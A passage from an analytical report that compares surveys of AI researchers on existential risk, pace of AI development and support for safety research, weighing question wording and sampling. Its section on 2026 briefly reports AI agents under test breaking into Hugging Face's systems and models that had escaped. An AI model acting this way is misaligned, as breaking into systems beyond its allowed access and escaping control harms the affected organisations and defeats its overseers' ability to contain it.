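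Respondents who didn't choose existential risk may still have been concerned about it, because the question let each person name only their greatest worry. A researcher who fears deepfakes most and extinction almost as much would count only towards misinformation. The question therefore can't support the broad answer in the title of an article by Karanam, a member of the UCL team: *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

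Answers in the UCL survey depended heavily on the format of the question. The survey also gave respondents a list of possible harms and let them tick several. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news. When the same people had to write down a single worry, 8.8% named misinformation, about a ninth as many. Part of the reason is that people who see a list think of harms they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. Still, a small share on an open question about the greatest worry doesn't mean that few people care about that harm. The ratio will vary by topic, so multiplying 3.4% by nine wouldn't give a sound estimate of how many researchers worry about extinction at all.

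Safety research, as ESPAI broadly defines it, could also address many of the worries that UCL's respondents named. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation, manipulation, fraud, bias, privacy, security and unexplainable models, together with alignment, existential risk and general safety, add up to about 55% of answers, counting some answers more than once. Researchers with any of these worries could want more safety research, and most of them named something other than extinction.

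A researcher can also want more safety research even if it ranks low among her concerns. For example, someone who worries most about unemployment might think that safety research gets a tiny share of the field's effort and should get slightly more. She would be among ESPAI's 70% but not UCL's 3%.

In the UCL survey, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. If the two surveys represent similar populations, at least six in ten researchers want more safety research without believing that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

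The 3% does count against reading ESPAI's result as a call for research on extinction in particular. O'Donovan and colleagues use the figure to counter an "AI safety" movement that, in their view, concentrates on long-term, speculative risks. The term has a broader meaning in ESPAI.

The UCL team also asked how government funding for AI should change in different areas, a question closer in form to ESPAI's. The paper describes clear support for healthcare and education and much weaker support for military AI, but doesn't mention safety research when describing the results. The team published the full list of questions in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

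### Studies of selected experts

Some studies report much more concern, but among people chosen for their expertise rather than to represent AI researchers in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which panel members give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody added new safeguards.

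An outcome could qualify as catastrophic by causing more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a far lower bar than the human extinction in ESPAI's questions. More importantly, the experts estimated how bad various harms might be and who should deal with them, but they weren't asked whether safety research should be prioritized more or less than it is now. A Delphi panel also isn't meant to be a random sample of a profession, and its members influence each other between rounds. Adding this study to ESPAI's trend after December 2024 would create a composition effect, because selected experts would replace a sample of conference authors.

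For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. This doesn't imply that 80% of all AI researchers agree, because the team found 15 participants through papers or workshops on related subjects and the other ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

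Eleven of the interview participants worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, a group that ESPAI probably under-represents. Researchers at these companies were less sceptical than academics about explosive growth in AI's abilities. There were too few interviews to show whether their views on safety research also differ.

### After the incidents of 2026

ESPAI's latest responses date from December 2024, so they can't reflect the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, as the evaluation organization METR reported in August.

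Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026) reports that by the end of July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if its risks outpaced human oversight. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) connects the petition to models that had escaped. We can't turn these signatures into a percentage of researchers without knowing how many others read the petition and declined to sign.

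The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes them as people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, which is a looser requirement than ESPAI's. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and a quarter preferred the current pace.

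About 55% therefore wanted a slowdown or a pause, compared with the 34% in ESPAI's 2024 wave who said slower progress would make them most optimistic. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about ten points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but the difference in the questions might. Cybernews asked about the most powerful models and offered a pause as an option, while ESPAI asked about AI progress worldwide over five years. Someone could want a pause in building the largest models and still hope for faster progress in medical AI.

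Even if opinion shifted, the poll can't show that the incidents caused the change. It came nearly two years after the ESPAI wave and, according to Alliancy, also followed the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had spoken of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. To isolate the effect of the summer, a pollster would have needed to ask similar researchers the same question shortly before it.

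In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This figure matches the Cybernews total and probably comes from the same poll, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Asked about the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of the poll's respondents chose malicious use, and another 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power. Both ranked ahead of alignment problems, which suggests that runaway AI had not become the main concern. Malicious use had also topped the list in the UCL survey two years earlier. Still, almost two thirds of the poll's respondents thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

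The reported answers are about danger and pace, so they can't be used to tell whether support for safety research has grown since 2024. A researcher who came to favour a slowdown after July 2026 may already have been among the 72% who wanted more safety research. Views on pace could therefore change a lot in the next ESPAI wave while the share who want more safety research hardly changes.
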